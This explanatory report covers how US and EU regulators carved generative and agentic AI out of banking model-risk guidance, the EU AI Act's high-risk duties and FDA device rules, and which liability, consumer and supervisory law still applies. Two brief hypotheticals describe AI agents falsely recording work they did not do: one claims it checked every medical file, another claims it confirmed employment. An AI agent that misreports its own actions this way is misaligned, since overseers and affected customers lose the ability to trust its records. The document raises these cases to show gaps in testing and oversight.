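# Regulatory carve-outs for generative and agentic AI, and the liability, consumer law and litigation that apply in their place

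## What a regulatory carve-out is and what it leaves in force

A regulatory carve-out is a decision that leaves a technology outside a rule, a guidance document or an enforcement programme that would otherwise cover it. In 2025 and 2026 several regulators, most of them in the United States, carved out generative and agentic AI. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. Agentic AI takes actions through software tools with little human review of each step. In some cases older software that does much the same job stayed under the rules. Public agencies made the carve-outs in banking, medicine and employment. In insurance, the exclusions are private terms that insurers write into the liability policies they sell to businesses.

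A carve-out rarely exempts a technology from all law. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website must still honor its contracts with customers, and an employer that uses software to sort job applications must still obey anti-discrimination statutes. How much a carve-out exempts depends on the kind of legal instrument it narrows.

### Statutes, regulations, guidance and supervision

Statutes, the laws that a legislature passes, are often general, and an agency works out the detail. It can do so by issuing a regulation, which US lawyers also call a legislative rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes a slow procedure in which the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and publishes the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The rule then has the force of law.

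The Yale law professor Parrillo (2018), in *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that guidance includes all general statements, short of binding regulations, that advise the public how an agency plans to use its discretion or interpret the law. Agencies can issue guidance without public comment, and the official justification is that it does not bind anyone in the way a regulation does.

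Companies mostly follow agency guidance anyway, largely because they want it. A statute may forbid something in vague terms and leave the agency to choose which violators to pursue. A company that guesses wrong about the agency's views finds out in an enforcement proceeding, after it has spent money acting on that guess. Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, industry and advocacy groups, and the lawyer for the home appliance makers told him that without guidance they would be "cast adrift". Parrillo estimated that most firms in most industries see guidance as a good thing most of the time. That is a guess based on interviews, not a count, but it fits with how much guidance agencies produce. He cites estimates that some agencies' guidance runs to twenty, forty or even two hundred times the page count of their regulations.

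Besides wanting guidance, companies can feel pressure to follow it. Parrillo concluded that guidance can be strongly coercive in certain circumstances, but that this is far from universal and officials typically do not intend it. One would expect such pressure in banking, because examiners from the agencies that supervise banks inspect their records and systems and can press managers to fix a weakness without first going to court. Banks therefore have good reason to read the guidance their examiners have read. Guidance can also matter in private lawsuits, where a claimant may offer it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

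The same informality makes guidance easy to remove. The Congressional Research Service notes that an agency can revoke guidance faster than a regulation, with fewer staff and less public involvement. To free a technology from a regulation, the agency usually has to go through notice and comment again.

### Five forms of carve-out

Regulators have used at least five methods, and they differ in how deep they cut.

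1. Exclusion by name: US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk management, which is a bank's testing, independent review and monitoring of the quantitative models it relies on.
2. A definition that turns on function: the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device or leaves it alone depending on what the software does, and some tools that advise doctors fall outside.
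3. Enforcement discretion, meaning an agency's announced choice not to enforce a rule that still applies: the FDA does not enforce its device requirements against certain low-risk health apps that may meet the definition of a device.
4. Withdrawal of guidance: the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, took down its guidance on AI in hiring in 2025.
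5. Postponement: the European Union put off the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk systems.

A carve-out made through a functional definition probably removes the most regulation. If software is not a device, the device statute does not apply to it, even if the agency would prefer that it did. When an agency withdraws guidance, by contrast, the statute remains in force and only the agency's explanation of how to comply is lost. An employer then has the same duty as before, with less help in meeting it.

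Enforcement discretion also leaves the rule in force, and a later administration can start enforcing it again. Until then, the people the rule protects have little recourse against the agency, since the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce in a particular case. Parrillo saw a related problem with all deregulation by guidance, because the agency need not ask for comments and may therefore shut out the people the statute protects.

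### The European postponement

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, whose developers (roughly, the act's "providers") must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible, and show that the systems are accurate and robust.

An AI system can become high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. It can also be part of a product that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and that needs an outside assessment before sale. The system is then high-risk if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself.

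The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the Annex III duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I duties by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

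The legislators' stated reason was lack of readiness. The technical standards that tell a developer how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would check. They did not find that the systems had turned out to be safer than expected. The uses that now wait include these:

| Field | Uses that wait | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and work | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates; decisions on promotion and dismissal; allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits; monitoring performance | 2 December 2027 |
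| Credit | Judging a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score, except to detect fraud | 2 December 2027 |
| Insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| Healthcare access | Public authorities' decisions on eligibility for healthcare services; triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical products | Most AI-enabled medical devices and diagnostics | 2 August 2028 |

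Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not of car or home insurance. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *High-risk AI systems* that there is also an exception for systems within the areas Annex III lists if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task.

Medical devices nearly got a larger carve-out. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply. *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, from the law firm Gleiss Lutz, reports that the Council and the Parliament rejected the move in their deal of 7 May 2026, so the act still covers AI in medical devices and only the date it applies to them changes. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* gives that date as 2 August 2028 for most such products. The issue may be reopened, because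 a separate revision of the medical device laws would make those laws the primary framework, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes. Machinery did get the sectoral treatment, and the Commission must write matching safety rules into machinery law by August 2028.

Some products may never have to comply, even after the postponement ends. Under the amended act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the date can go on selling identical units without new certification. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A company therefore has some reason to launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and then leave its design unchanged. It is hard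 to tell how much the exemption will help providers of generative AI, because developers often replace the underlying models and a replacement may well count as a significant change.

Some AI rules already apply in Europe in the meantime. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, the duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the transparency rules since August 2026. One of the transparency rules requires developers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as such, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Existing laws on data protection, discrimination and medical devices also continue to apply.

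### Technical words and legal categories

"Generative" and "agentic" describe what a system does, whereas "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so an unchanged model can leave the category when others surpass it. The three categories overlap, since a single frontier model can draft a letter to a borrower and, if given access to the bank's email system, send it.

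The U.S. Code's definition of artificial intelligence is broader than generative and agentic AI. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans define, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments, which includes both a twenty-year-old credit-scoring system and the newest AI agent. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still use both terms. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order gives the new term the old statutory definition and leaves existing statutes and regulations unchanged, so SI in a federal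 document does not mean AI that surpasses humans.

When US federal policy singles out frontier AI, it uses its own test. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates the category of "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A model could be the best in the world at medicine or law and not qualify, and outsiders cannot see the threshold. The order imposes no binding duty on developers of covered models. They may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and the order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial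 Intelligence* also describes the scheme as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

European law mostly classifies AI systems by how they are used. A general-purpose model is part of a high-risk system when an employer uses it to rank job applicants, but not when the marketing department uses it to write slogans. The terms "generative" and "agentic" do appear in one part of the Omnibus, a list of codes that specifies which kinds of AI an outside assessor is competent to examine. One code covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". But many agents are built on general-purpose models and would already fall under the generative code, so it is unclear what the drafters thought would be left for the second code.

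These mismatches matter whenever a regulator defines a carve-out with a technical term. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read income figures off payslips and then feeds the figures to a conventional scoring model. An exclusion for generative AI might cover the whole arrangement or only its first step. Classifying systems by use avoids this ambiguity, since scoring a person's credit is a listed use whatever the technique. But that approach is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, which has no single use until somebody gives it a task.

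### The law that remains

Most of the law that applies regardless of these categories is enforced after the event, through claims and lawsuits. Under negligence law, a person or company must pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. In a case about AI, the claimant has to show what a careful developer (the company that trained the model) or deployer (the organisation that put the system to use) would have done differently.

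Product liability holds a maker or seller responsible for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. How far it applies to AI is uncertain because US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

Consumer protection statutes prohibit companies from treating customers unfairly or deceiving them. In the United States, a state attorney general can sue under these statutes, so enforcement doesn't depend on an injured customer who can afford a lawyer.

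Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. It can reveal a developer's test results and internal messages even if regulators lack the power to ask for them or choose not to.

Each of these can create an alignment incentive, meaning a cost or reward that gives a developer or deployer reason to make an AI system behave as its users and affected third parties are entitled to expect. The incentive is uneven because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more likely than others to lead to a legal claim. Suppose an AI agent handles claims for a health insurer. If it refuses to pay for an operation by citing a policy clause that does not exist, the patient has a refusal letter and a bill, and can sue the insurer. If it instead records that it checked every medical file when it opened only one in ten, but its decisions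 happen to be correct, no patient has lost anything, so nobody has a negligence claim. The false entries may stay in the insurer's records until a lawsuit about something else reveals them. A tester could have caught the problem before launch by comparing the agent's records with its actual behaviour.

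## Banking: the exclusion of generative and agentic AI from model risk guidance

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, guidance on how US banks should check software before relying on it. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with guidance that explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC partly filled the gap that November by giving its examiners a separate framework for those systems.

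The OCC supervises national banks, which include most of the largest banks. The Federal Reserve supervises some state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks, and the FDIC supervises the other state-chartered banks. Each state-chartered bank is also supervised by an agency of its own state.

### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

SR 11-7 was a response to the 2008 financial crisis. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, banks had relied on risk and valuation models that underestimated how strongly losses would move together under stress, and those models had faced too little independent challenge.

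As a remedy, the supervisors said that a bank developing a model should write down what it is for, explain the theory behind it, check the data, and test how it behaves over a wide range of inputs, including extreme ones. People who had not built the model and did not stand to gain from its use should then validate it, judging whether the design made sense and, after launch, whether the model still worked as markets and customers changed.

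Validators should also compare a model's outputs with what actually happened, which supervisors call outcomes analysis. If a model predicts that 4% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank later checks what percentage did.

All of this depended on "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough knowledge to find a model's flaws and enough standing to get them fixed. A junior analyst who reports to the head of lending may spot an error in a lending model but be unable to stop its use. The supervisors also asked for an inventory of all models and a review of each at least once a year.

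### Why a language model fits these steps badly

These steps depend on a bank being able to say what a model is for, see how it works, and eventually learn whether its output was right. All three are difficult with a large language model, the kind of generative AI that produces text.

The developer trains the model for general use, on data the bank usually cannot inspect. The bank may add only a page of instructions and access to some files. The same model may summarise complaints for one department and draft credit memos for another, and evidence that it does the first job well is only weak evidence that it does the second well.

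A language model's design is also harder to judge than that of a credit-scoring regression. A validator can check whether the regression gives each input a sensible weight, but hardly any of a language model's billions of weights correspond to something a loan officer would recognise.

Outcomes analysis is hard to apply for a different reason. A bank can eventually check a forecast of default against what the borrower did, but no later event shows whether a summary of a loan file was good. Staff can grade a sample of summaries, but they may disagree, and the model may produce different summaries of the same file. The developer may also replace the model several times a year, so an annual review could describe a system the bank no longer uses.

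Besides accuracy, validators now have to consider what an agent is allowed to do, which systems it can reach, and what happens when it receives another agent's mistake as input. The American Banker column points out that SR 11-7 dealt with individual models, each with a named owner and a validator, whereas agents often work in chains.

It is unclear whether SR 11-7, issued in 2011, ever covered such systems. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A language model computes probabilities for each next word, but the bank uses the resulting text. Under that definition, a chatbot that estimates a borrower's income was arguably a model, but one that drafts letters arguably was not.

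A bank can still test an agent by running it more than once on several thousand old loan files for which the bank already knows the right answers, then counting the errors and inconsistencies. The poor fit is a reason to use different tests, but it does little to justify having none.

### The guidance of April 2026

The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13 and the FDIC as FIL-15-2026. For older models, the guidance keeps the main elements of SR 11-7, including validation, outcomes analysis, monitoring and effective challenge.

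The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) narrows the definition of a model to a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The new definition adds the word "complex" and drops the 2011 reference to mathematical theories. The agencies also expressly exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

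A footnote to this definition excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance. The only reason the agencies give is that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and they do not define "generative" or "agentic". They say that a bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The bank therefore still has to control the system, but the agencies no longer describe how. The footnote confirms that the guidance applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so a machine-learning model that scores credit applications remains in scope.

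The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. Most US banks are far smaller. When the FDIC adopted the 2011 guidance in 2017, it set its own general threshold at $1 billion. Banks below $30 billion can still come within the new guidance if they rely heavily on complex models or have moved beyond ordinary community banking. For the rest, the carve-out made little difference, since the guidance would have had little relevance to their AI even without it.

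Under the guidance, non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", meaning that examiners will not formally fault a bank for departing from it. This change is smaller than it may appear, because each agency already had a regulation, adopted in 2021 and cited in the new document, under which examiners do not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. According to a footnote, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly more careful, stating that non-compliance "alone" will bring no criticism.

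The tone did change from the 2011 document, which repeatedly set out what banks "should" do. The new one mostly describes what "sound practice involves". It does not set a yearly review, and the timing of validation can vary with the model. An examiner who wants a bank to test a scoring model more thoroughly now has to argue that the weakness is unsafe or breaks a law.

The exclusion of generative AI was part of a broader retreat from detailed expectations about models of all kinds. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists four documents that the OCC rescinded at the same time, including its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

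### The case for the exclusion and the objections to it

Ten days after the guidance came out, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision explained the exclusion in a speech, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had over time applied the old guidance beyond its purpose and in unintended ways, and that new technology may need a different approach. She expected other risk management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI.

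More broadly, Bowman argued that supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks, the kind that cause banks to fail. She also worried that guidance could keep smaller banks from adopting new tools, because they have fewer resources than larger competitors.

Bowman described the April document as a clarification that model risk guidance does not apply to generative AI. But if supervisors had been applying it, as she also said, the document removed what had been a requirement in practice. In the same speech, she asked which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI, although the agencies had just excluded the most important kinds, generative and agentic AI, from the guidance for the time being.

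The critics mostly accept that SR 11-7 was a bad fit. The American Banker column says the agencies were right to remove a framework that was creating uncertainty and slowing careful deployment, but objects that they did not replace it. The column predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and monitors its agents, with no agreed standard for judging the answers. It cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. Those figures cover companies in general, and banks may well be ahead on governance because they have validation departments.

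The column's argument about legal status is weaker. It infers that SR 11-7 carried full supervisory weight, whatever its label, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. But that act requires agencies to send rules to Congress for possible disapproval, and its definition of a rule covers much ordinary guidance, so a document can be a rule under the act without binding any bank.

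In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) interprets the agencies as signalling that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, and argues that banks must address the risks regardless. This is plainly right as a matter of law, but banks may spend less on testing when no supervisor has described the tests. Validators could cite SR 11-7 when a business line wanted to launch early, and without it they will probably lose some of those arguments.

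A further objection is that the April guidance's own advice on older models is loose enough to fit many language models. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests comparing the model with others or using measures of interpretability. It asks banks to test the performance of vendor products even though they may never see the code or the training data. It also lets a bank that urgently needs a model use it before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The agencies could have applied these passages to generative AI and asked for comments on the remaining difficulties. Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason to withdraw general principles, which are meant to outlast particular techniques.

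### How supervision returned

In its April bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies would issue a request for information on model risk management "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The request would collect comments that could inform new guidance, but it would not itself be guidance or impose any requirements on banks.

Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported in October that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were meanwhile asking banks about their use of advanced AI. According to unnamed sources, the regulators wanted to know whether banks deploy Chinese-developed technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions mostly concern cyberattacks and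 financial stability, so a bank could answer them all well and still have a loan agent that misreads payslips.

State regulators acted before the OCC did. On 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2026) released a resource to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies. It contains questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026), and it covers the generative systems that the federal guidance excludes (PYMNTS, 2026).

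State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, so the playbook has a wide reach. But most of the biggest lenders are national banks, which the states do not examine.

Later that month, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, with the attorneys general, who want Congress to take the opposite approach. The warning has no legal effect, but it may matter more as a sign of where attorneys general will use the consumer protection powers they already have.

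Guidance on third parties may be at least as important as guidance on models, because most banks get their language models from outside developers. The agencies' 2023 third-party guidance covers the whole relationship with a supplier, from checks before signing a contract to plans for ending it, and has no exclusion for generative AI. Bowman said in her speech that this guidance had a vague scope and should not be a barrier to new technology, and that the agencies were working to simplify it. They have since proposed a replacement. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), a notice of 13 November, gave the public more time to respond. The credit union regulator is also taking part. Until the agencies finish, the 2023 guidance still gives a bank reason to ask a developer for test results, and to look elsewhere if the developer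 refuses.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is the most direct response to the April exclusion. It introduced a framework for examining how banks use AI in ordinary business. The title follows Executive Order 14434, which made "Super Intelligence" (SI) the federal term for AI. The OCC says in a footnote that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because the April principles already cover the others. It discloses in another footnote that it prepared the document with the help of SI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

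The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. Two components appear under two pillars each.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if it gets something wrong | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | What could prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | Cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls |
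| Oversight | Who watches the system and who answers for it | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | How the bank copes with a failure | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Whether the controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

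The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. The OCC suggests classifying a system by those consequences, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

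The April guidance excluded simple rule-based software from its definition of a model because no statistical theory lies behind it. It also excluded agentic AI, so a rule-based agent was excluded on both grounds. In November, the OCC used the same kind of software as its example of high risk. Classifying systems by their consequences also means examiners do not have to decide whether a system is generative.

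Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the components. Before deployment, a bank may record what a system is and is not designed to do, which data it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. A "human in the loop" approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a "human on the loop" monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. Having a human on the loop is cheaper but gives less protection when an agent acts faster than a person can follow.

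In this framework, the OCC considers some principles of model risk management instructive for generative systems, but allows the scope, frequency and independence of that work to reflect how fast a system changes, whether it gives the same answer twice, and how far the bank depends on a third party's model. Much the same difficulties made SR 11-7 a bad fit. The OCC treats them as reasons to adjust the testing, which the agencies chose not to do in April.

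A separate part of the framework gives an example of how to sort uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC offers the tiers as an aid to examiners, and a bank may classify its systems differently.

### What legal weight the framework has

The framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that it creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own systems. Throughout, the framework describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Examiners should not treat super intelligence (SI) as a separate category of risk, and a bank need not set a separate limit on how much SI risk it will accept.

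The examiner guidance will probably have some force in practice. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, observes that banks typically follow such guidance closely even though it lacks the force of a rule. A compliance officer who knows that the examiner's document has a heading for testing will want evidence of testing to show the examiner. Parrillo found the same behaviour across regulated industries.

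If a bank has nothing to show an examiner, the examiner can't cite the framework as a standard that the bank has broken, and has to rely on a statute, a regulation, or the general prohibition on unsafe and unsound practices. That prohibition is broad, and Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued before the framework appeared that examiners already had tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. But the agencies have recently made those tools harder to use. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap new policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. If those policies stay, an examiner might use the framework to identify a badly tested agent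 but be unable to press the bank to fix it until the weakness has become serious.

All three agencies issued the April exclusion, but the OCC issued the framework alone, for its own examiners. The framework therefore does not apply to the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, which are the federal supervisors of state-chartered banks. State examiners can use the CSBS playbook, so nearly every US bank has an examiner who can use one of the two documents. Two similar banks may still get different questions depending on who granted their charters.

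### A scoring model and a loan agent under the three documents

Consider a national bank with $50 billion in assets that makes personal loans using two systems. One is a regression that estimates the probability p that an applicant will default:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4 + 2 × (debt ÷ income) + 0.7 × (missed payments)

An applicant whose debts equal 40% of yearly income and who has missed one payment gets a score of −4 + 0.8 + 0.7 = −2.5, which corresponds to a default probability of about 7.6%. A validator can check this model by reading it. Each missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default, because e^0.7 is about 2, and the validator can check whether past loans support that. Outcomes analysis is just as simple. If the bank lends to 10,000 people with an average predicted default rate of 4%, it expects 400 defaults. If defaults were independent of each other, chance would typically move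 that count by about 20. If 600 people default, the model is wrong or the economy has changed, and the bank has to investigate in either case.

The other system is an agent built on a language model. It reads the application, asks for missing documents, confirms employment, enters the figures into the regression, writes up the decision, and releases the money if the loan is small. Suppose each file takes eight steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it handles about 92% of files without a mistake (0.99 to the power of eight), so roughly one file in thirteen contains an error even though every step looks reliable when tested alone.

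Some of the agent's errors would never appear in the default rate. If an employer's website fails to load but the agent still records that it confirmed the job, most applicants will have the job they claimed, and most will repay. The bank will discover the error only if someone compares the agent's written record with the log of what it did.

| | Scoring regression | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011) | Covered in full, with independent validation and a yearly review | Partly covered at best; the steps that produce figures look like a model, but the guidance had no test for permission to move money |
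| April 2026 guidance | Covered, with flexible timing and no criticism for non-compliance alone | Excluded; the bank's own risk management decides the controls |
| OCC framework (November 2026) | Remains mainly under the April guidance | Covered; examiners may look at permissions, human approval, testing, logs, the vendor and the fallback plan |

In April the agent's work was still subject to some review. The regression was still a model, and the agencies list input quality among the things that determine a model's risk. A validator reviewing the regression could therefore ask where the income figures came from and discover the agent's reading errors. The validator would have missed the false employment record, since employment status isn't an input to the regression.

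Under the OCC framework, an examiner can question the agent's risks directly. Releasing money is hard to reverse and affects customers, so the agent should rank high on most of the factors the OCC lists. The examiner might ask why no person approves the payment, or whether anyone has compared the agent's records with its logs. The bank could respond by removing the agent's power to release funds, which would reduce the risk without improving the model. Under all three documents, the bank has the same duties to the applicant, such as explaining a refusal of credit.

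### Singapore, Canada and the United Kingdom

Supervisors in these three countries have kept generative AI in scope. Since May 2024, the United Kingdom's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its model risk principles to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Its definition of a model resembles the one in SR 11-7, except that the output can be qualitative, so text can count. The authority also asks banks to consider extending relevant controls to important rule-based methods that are not models, whereas the US agencies excluded such methods from their definition in April.

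Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a revised guideline on model risk, E-23, in September 2025. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, and it makes no exception for generative ones. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks. It does not take effect until May 2027, so until then Canadian institutions also face less detailed expectations.

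The Monetary Authority of Singapore chose to write separate guidelines on AI. The draft it released for comment in November 2025 applies to all financial institutions and explicitly includes generative AI and AI agents. Under the draft, institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls in proportion. The OCC gave its examiners something similar a year later, but the Singapore proposal is written for the institutions themselves.

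These differences affect banks that operate in several countries. If a US bank's London subsidiary comes under the British principles, the British authority expects it to validate its language models, while in the US the same group may decide for itself whether to validate them. Bowman, who also chairs a committee of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has said that regulators should consider how closely their expectations on AI should match. Her committee is preparing a report on sound practices for using AI, and she expected a draft for comment in the third quarter of 2026.

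## Medicine: software that falls outside the definition of a medical device

Congress created most of the medical carve-out. US law defines a medical device largely by what its maker intends it to do, such as diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and software can be a device on its own. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including some that advises clinicians. In January 2026 the FDA began to interpret the exclusion more broadly and widened a separate policy on wellness products.

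Software that falls outside the definition of a medical device is not subject to the requirements for devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the requirements that apply to every device, including reporting adverse events, registering with the FDA and running a quality system. Most AI devices fall in the middle of three risk classes, so their makers must generally also show the FDA before sale that the product is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully sold.

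### The four criteria

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
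3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) classes a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. A program can qualify for the exclusion if it works from a radiologist's written report, but not if it reads the scan itself.

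The fourth criterion is the hardest for developers to meet. The FDA recommends that they describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, what data they used, and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies. In the agency's view, software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it uses only ordinary medical records.

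Congress allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to bring an excluded software function back under the device rules, after notice and comment, by finding that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

Under its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave a clinician one specific answer instead of a list of options. A developer could therefore have avoided regulation by having the software add a second-best treatment to its answer, whether or not doctors wanted a second option.

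The FDA dropped that statement in its guidance of 6 January 2026 (reissued on 29 January with a minor correction). If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is software that predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But the FDA will still regulate the second tool if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

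Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that it is unclear where the line falls between "24 hours" and "future". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that "clinically appropriate" is also undefined. This second gap looks worse for generative AI. The developer of a conventional tool can check in advance whether each output is the only reasonable one. A language model composes a new answer for every patient, so its developer would have to predict that it will give a single answer only when no other answer is reasonable.

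The wellness policy changed on the same day. By statute, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease is not a device. The FDA also declines to enforce its rules against other low-risk wellness products. In 2025 it had told WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, that estimating blood pressure was inherently a medical function. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that products that estimate blood pressure without piercing the skin can now count as wellness products if they are strictly for wellness uses and meet further conditions. For example, they must not guide specific clinical action, and any values that mimic clinical ones must be validated. RAPS's *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices* adds that some minimally invasive glucose wearables also qualify, if the maker warns diabetic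 and pre-diabetic people against using them to understand their insulin response.

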